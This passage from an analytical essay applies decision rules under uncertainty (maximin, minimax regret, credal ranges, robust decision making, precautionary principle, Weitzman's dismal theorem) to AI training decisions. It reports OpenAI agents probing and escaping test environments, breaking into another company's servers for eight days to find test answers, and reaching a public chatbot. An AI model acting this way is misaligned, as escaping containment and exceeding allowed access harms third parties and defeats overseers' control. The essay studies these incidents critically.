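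Holding the largest run while smaller ones continued comes closest to applying the theory of staged deployment to training. OpenAI wanted the smaller runs to reveal how the model behaved, test the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment. The smaller runs can do the first two even if the larger run produces a more capable model, but evidence of alignment is less likely to carry over to that model. The probing before July increased during training, so a short run might have ended before much of it appeared.

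### A working system or a late reaction

OpenAI's defenders can point out that a 2023 rule changed what the company did in 2026, when following it was expensive. Fortune called the resulting pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, reported that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, was proud that it was "erring on the side of caution".

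Constantin was less impressed, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and a model close to the Critical threshold would put more strain on the containment that kept failing. Mowshowitz was harsher. He considered the July attack a total failure of alignment training, infrastructure and supervision, because OpenAI had lowered a new model's safeguards, instructed it to hack things and left it alone for a week.

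OpenAI's decisions about Astra support the first view, because it imposed restrictions after an ability test, before anyone had traced an attack to that model. Its reactions to the two escapes support the second. In July and September, OpenAI did not stop the runs until models had escaped, although weeks of warning signs preceded the July attack. A system that worked well would have stopped the training run when agents began probing their environment more often. OpenAI had records that showed this happening but did not monitor all of them.

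The second pause is harder to interpret. Condon reported that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Frequent pauses could mean that containment keeps failing, or that OpenAI now stops for smaller failures. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Reaching a public chatbot was far less serious than breaking into another company's servers, and Altman still considered the July attack the most severe event so far. OpenAI nevertheless responded to the lesser incident by halting almost everything its most capable models did with tools. A lower threshold for stopping is an improvement, and a desirable response from a company that had just discovered gaps in its new restrictions.

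Reacting after a failure works only if the first failure is survivable, however low the threshold for reacting is. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Its agents had been inside another company's systems for eight days before OpenAI began to stop them. OpenAI could still investigate, repair and resume because the agents were only looking for the answers to a test.

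## Choosing when the odds cannot be trusted

If OpenAI had put a probability on the danger of its next training run, critics could have disputed it. Some decision rules need only a rough probability, and others need none. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that loss-of-control scenarios are only weakly plausible. It still argues that governance cannot rest on probability estimates alone, because regulators have incomplete information and the possible losses are lopsided.

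### Four rules on the running example

*Maximin*, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* also takes missed opportunities into account. *Regret* is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest. A *ruin cap* excludes any option whose chance of ruin exceeds an agreed limit, then selects the one with the highest expected value among the rest.

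The table applies these rules and expected value to the running example, with a 5% chance that the system is unsafe and a ruin cap of 1%.

| Course of action | Expected value | Worst case | Greatest regret | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not proceed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Go ahead without the test | +45 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Test first | +65.5 | −210 | 210 | 1% |
| **What the rule picks** | Test first | Do not proceed | Do not proceed | Test first |

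If the system is safe, a developer who refuses it misses out on 100, and one who tests it first misses out on 20 on average. If the system is unsafe, refusing is the right choice, and testing first leads to an average loss of 210. Testing first has the highest expected value over a wide range of odds, but its worst-case average loss of 210 is larger than the 100 a developer could miss out on by refusing.

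The −210 is an average over the test's results. A developer who used the worst single result instead would score testing at −1,010, because the delay adds to the loss. Under maximin, testing would then rank below going ahead untested, the most careless option, although not proceeding would still rank first.

Maximin also does not account for the size of the gain. It would rule out the project even if a safe system were worth a million. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine climate and economics, describes maximin as often too conservative for this sort of reason. Minimax regret depends on the gain, and its recommendation would switch to testing if a safe system were worth more than 210 or if the test wrongly cleared fewer than 9% of unsafe systems.

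Minimax regret has a defect, however, because removing an option it would not select can change its choice between the others. Suppose a safe system is worth 225. The rule then selects testing, since refusing could mean a regret of 225. If a regulator bans proceeding untested, the maximum regret from refusing falls to 192.5, and the rule selects refusing instead.

The ruin cap avoids both problems but needs an estimate of the danger. If the estimate is 5%, testing just meets the 1% limit. If it is 6%, testing exceeds the limit, and the developer has to give up a project worth about +63. A disagreement of one percentage point could therefore decide whether the project goes ahead, much as it can near the break-even probability.

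### A range instead of a number

A developer who cannot defend an estimate of 5% may be able to defend a range from 1% to 15%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a range as a "credal committee", in which each member holds one exact probability and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

In the running example, testing first is worth +77 to the most optimistic member and +36.5 to the most pessimistic. Every member prefers it to not proceeding, so the developer can reject not proceeding without settling on a probability for the danger. The members disagree about going ahead untested, which is worth +89 to the most optimistic and −65 to the most pessimistic. Those who put the danger below about 2.5% prefer it to testing first.

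Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast three rules for such cases. All three reject an option if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. They differ in what else they reject:

- **Γ-maximin** picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Here that is testing, at +36.5.
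- **Maximality** allows any option unless a single alternative beats it across the whole range. It allows both testing and going ahead.
- **E-admissibility** allows an option only if it is best at some probability in the range. It also allows both.

Maximality can be too permissive. Suppose the range is 1% to 30%, and the only available test is a worthless one that clears 90% of systems whether or not they are safe. No committee member thinks running it is best. But going ahead is better than testing only below about 18%, and not proceeding is better than testing only above about 8%. Since neither alternative beats testing across the whole range, maximality allows the developer to pay for a worthless test, while E-admissibility rules it out.

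Γ-maximin gives a clear recommendation, but it depends on the pessimistic end of the range. If that end were above 27.6%, the rule would recommend not proceeding instead, and with a range from 0% to 100% it becomes ordinary maximin. The quality of the test may also be uncertain. For a range of 1% to 15%, testing beats not proceeding at every probability in the range only if the test wrongly clears fewer than about 44% of unsafe systems.

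Evidence can narrow a range of probabilities. If a system passes the test in the running example, the range shrinks from 1%–15% to 0.2%–3.8%, which is below the break-even probability of 9.1%. If the system fails, the range becomes 7.5%–59%, and the most optimistic member would still want to go ahead because 7.5% is below break-even. A developer that intends not to go ahead after a failed test should therefore commit to that before running the test.

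But no evidence can narrow a range that starts at 0% to 100%. Evidence can also widen a range, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose everyone agrees that the danger is exactly 10%, but nobody has any idea what share of unsafe systems the test clears, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. The danger could then be anywhere from 0% to 11% after a pass, and anywhere from 0% to 53% after a failure. The developer started with one number and ends up with a range either way. Some philosophers see dilation as a sign that the theory is faulty. Dilation seems reasonable here, because each committee member has interpreted the result correctly given their own view of the test.

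The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection, about several decisions in a row. Someone offers two bets on a coin that may be biased to any degree. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5, but a person who judges each bet alone may not prefer either one to refusing, and so may turn down both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some rules for ranges forbid turning down both, though they give strange advice elsewhere. For a developer, the lesson is to judge projects together if their risks offset one another.

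### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed *robust decision making* for problems where experts cannot agree on a model, let alone on probabilities. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model many times, changing the assumptions each time. They look for the conditions in which it fails, then revise the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably across many possible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

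Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared ways of making decisions using a simulated lake. A town gains by letting pollution into the lake, but beyond some unknown level the water changes abruptly and perhaps permanently. They tested expected value, the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness: trading some performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, doing well enough over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. The three versions of robustness led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different policies to choose from.

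The running example shows how the approach works, though it has only three options. Suppose a choice is good enough if its expected value is within 20 of the best available. Testing first meets this standard if the danger is below about 34%, going ahead untested meets it below about 5%, and not proceeding meets it above about 21%. Testing is therefore good enough for someone who considers only dangers between 1% and 15%, while not proceeding falls short across that whole range.

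But if that person considered everything from 0% to 100%, not proceeding would be good enough over 79% of the range and testing over only 34%. Choosing which futures to include therefore has much the same effect as estimating probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this worry in *Tough enough?*, asking whether the method implicitly relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. They also question why anyone should settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

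Some researchers use probabilities for only part of the problem. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 climate-economy models from the published literature. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model, but applies minimax regret across the models because nobody agrees on how likely each is to be right. As the title indicates, this approach favours faster cuts in emissions.

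A developer could treat the dispute over alignment in the same way. Suppose the danger is 5% under an optimistic model, where the test works as in the running example, and 50% under a pessimistic model, where the test is the worthless one.

| Course of action | Expected value, optimistic model | Expected value, pessimistic model | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not proceed | 0 | 0 | 65.5 |
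| Go ahead without the test | +45 | −450 | 450 |
| Test first | +65.5 | −415 | 415 |

Minimax regret now favours not proceeding by a wide margin. Expected value also favours not proceeding, for anyone who gives the pessimistic model more than about a 14% chance of being right. Testing was robust to errors in the estimated danger, but not to errors in assumptions about the test itself. A developer that took the pessimistic model seriously would need an option that works under both models, such as running the system where it could do little harm.

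*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for a whole country. It calls for the United States to prioritize measures that would prevent a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

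### The precautionary principle

The rules so far treat ruin as a large loss. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that ruin is a different kind of loss and should not be handled by weighing costs against benefits. They would forbid any action that might ruin society as a whole until scientists are nearly certain it is safe, with the burden of proof on the people who want to act.

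They limit this principle to harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. Nuclear power on a small scale falls outside it, because an accident would do local damage, and so does vaccination. An AI system able to escape human control would fall within it. Their case rests on two further claims:

1. Small risks of ruin add up. Someone who accepts a one in 10,000 risk once has reason to accept it again, and with endless repetition ruin is certain.
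2. The cost of ruin is effectively infinite, because the loss continues for all future time. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs any finite benefit.

The claim about repetition holds only if the risk does not shrink. If a civilisation faced a 1% risk and then halved it at each further step, the total would never reach 2%. Whether AI development looks like this depends on whether each system makes the next one safer, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

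If ruin is infinitely bad, every action that might cause it is forbidden, however small the chance, so the argument rules out everything unless some risks count as zero. Taleb and his co-authors accept this and argue that scratching one's nose, for example, carries no risk of ruin, because nature has produced trillions of small variations every day for billions of years without destroying life. An unprecedented technology has no such record, so the principle would forbid it if scientists could not dispel every suspicion that it might cause ruin.

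Refusing to build AI may also leave some risk of extinction, for example from an engineered disease. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. With finite numbers, they can be compared. Suppose that in the running example the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and not proceeding leaves a 5% chance of ruin that a safe system would prevent. The chance of ruin is then 10% from going ahead and 5% from refusing. Testing first lowers it to about 2.9%, because the test catches most unsafe systems and passes most safe ones, which then prevent the other risk. Someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would therefore test, but would refuse if refusing carried no risk.

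Taleb and his co-authors answer this sort of argument in discussing genetically modified crops. They compare supporters' claim that the crops would prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. In their view, the world could relieve hunger in less dangerous ways, such as burning less maize as fuel. They prefer removing the cause of a danger to adding a new technology to counteract it.

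That reply is good where a safer remedy exists, as it often does. For example, better vaccines and monitoring would reduce the danger from engineered disease without superintelligence. The reply is less convincing when the danger is a rival's AI, because a developer that holds back does not remove that danger. Amodei worries about this danger from authoritarian states. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he repeated this worry in the essay announcing a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model. The worry therefore counts much more against stopping permanently than against a short delay.

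### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion from within expected-value reasoning. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to have one more unit of consumption guaranteed in the future. Let *Y* be the natural logarithm of future consumption divided by today's. The answer is the average value of

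β*e*^(−η*Y*)

where β discounts the future and η measures risk aversion. A unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little, so bad futures count heavily.

If *Y* follows a bell curve whose spread is known, this average is finite. Weitzman points out that people have to estimate the spread from limited experience, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than the bell curve implies. For example, a result five standard deviations below average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If there is a 1% chance that the true spread is three times as large, that rises to about one in 2,100. This correction resembles the one Ord and colleagues make for the chance that a safety argument is wrong.

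When the spread is unknown, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, which statisticians call a *fat tail*, while the harm grows exponentially. If the probability falls as 1/*s*⁴ and the value of an extra unit rises as *e*²ˢ, their product is about 35 for a disaster of size 5 and about 49,000 for one of size 10. Because this product keeps growing, the average value of an extra unit has no limit. More data makes the tail thinner but can't make the average finite, because no finite record contains enough extreme disasters to establish how likely they are.

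This *dismal theorem* has three premises:

- People have to learn the scale of the danger from finite evidence.
- Their aversion to risk does not fade as consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing known in advance limits how bad the loss could be.

Most objections concern the last premise. If there is a worst possible loss, the average is finite. Weitzman agreed and put a limit into his model, based on how much people value the survival of civilisation. But he showed that the recommended policy then depends heavily on that value, which nobody can measure. In one of his examples, civilisation is worth about 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, and people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of its end. By the same formula, the figure would be 33% if civilisation were worth 100 times a year's consumption and 98% if it were worth 10,000 times.

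In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, which seems the right way to read the theorem. The theorem does not apply to the running example, where the loss stops at −1,000, but its basic ideas are still relevant because the break-even probability depends on how large a loss the developer assumes.

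Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so possible disasters to which the theorem might apply. He also asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as geoengineering, and admitted he didn't know. The theorem supports caution, but it doesn't establish how much is warranted or which option is the cautious one.

The debate over genetically modified crops shows how much these arguments depend on scientific judgement. Weitzman thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the artificial ones compete poorly in the wild. Taleb and his co-authors draw the opposite conclusion from nature's long record, because engineered genes spread without the same slow selection. Both give special weight to ruin but disagree about whether this technology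 could cause it.

### When to estimate and when to reduce exposure

Neither approach is better for every decision. Four features of a decision do most to determine which one suits it.

| Feature of the decision | Favours handicapping | Favours reducing exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies for the event | Good, with a long record of similar cases | Poor, or untested where it matters |
| Stakes | Divisible, so an error costs only part of the total | All or nothing |
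| Delay | Costly | Cheap |
| Tests | Weak, so waiting reveals little | Strong enough to change the decision |

Good proxies make an estimate worth acting on. Divisible stakes make its errors survivable, since a developer can commit a little on a doubtful estimate and more on a firm one. Even minimax regret stops refusing outright if the project is divisible. If the developer in the running example could test and run about a third of it, the greatest regret would drop to 72, below the 100 for refusing. (Divisible stakes also make staging easier, so they count against handicapping less than they count for caution about anything indivisible.)

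Waiting is less valuable when delay causes larger losses or the test is weaker. At a 5% danger, testing first is better than going ahead at once as long as the loss from delay is less than about 30. If that loss is 10, testing first is better as long as the test wrongly clears fewer than 61% of unsafe systems. Beyond either limit, the developer does better to act on its estimate.

Weak tests don't justify trusting a weak estimate, though. A developer with poor proxies and poor tests has little to base a decision on, and must either refuse or find protection that works without detecting the fault, such as isolating the system. If the stake is indivisible, refusing is usually better, unless refusing is comparably dangerous.

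### The conditions applied to OpenAI's largest run

In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained on a smaller scale. The four conditions mostly support that choice.

The proxies were poor, because OpenAI could forecast the model's ability much better than its behaviour. The stakes were only partly divisible. OpenAI could split the computation into smaller runs, but a model able to break out of its environment might do so at any point in the large run, so completing only half of it would not necessarily halve the damage.

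Delay had serious downsides, but a hold of some weeks was far less harmful than another attack like the one in July might have been. Smaller runs tested the safeguards better than they tested the aims of a more capable model.

That last limitation means the case for the hold weakens with time. Suppose the payoffs are those of the running example, the large run has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe model, and smaller runs can reveal the faults in only half of unsafe models. Each round of smaller runs costs 10 and catches half of the detectable faults that remain. The project is worth −10 with no smaller runs, about +5 with one round, +8 with two and +4 with three. After two clean rounds, OpenAI would need a different kind of evidence, because a third round would cost more than it was worth.
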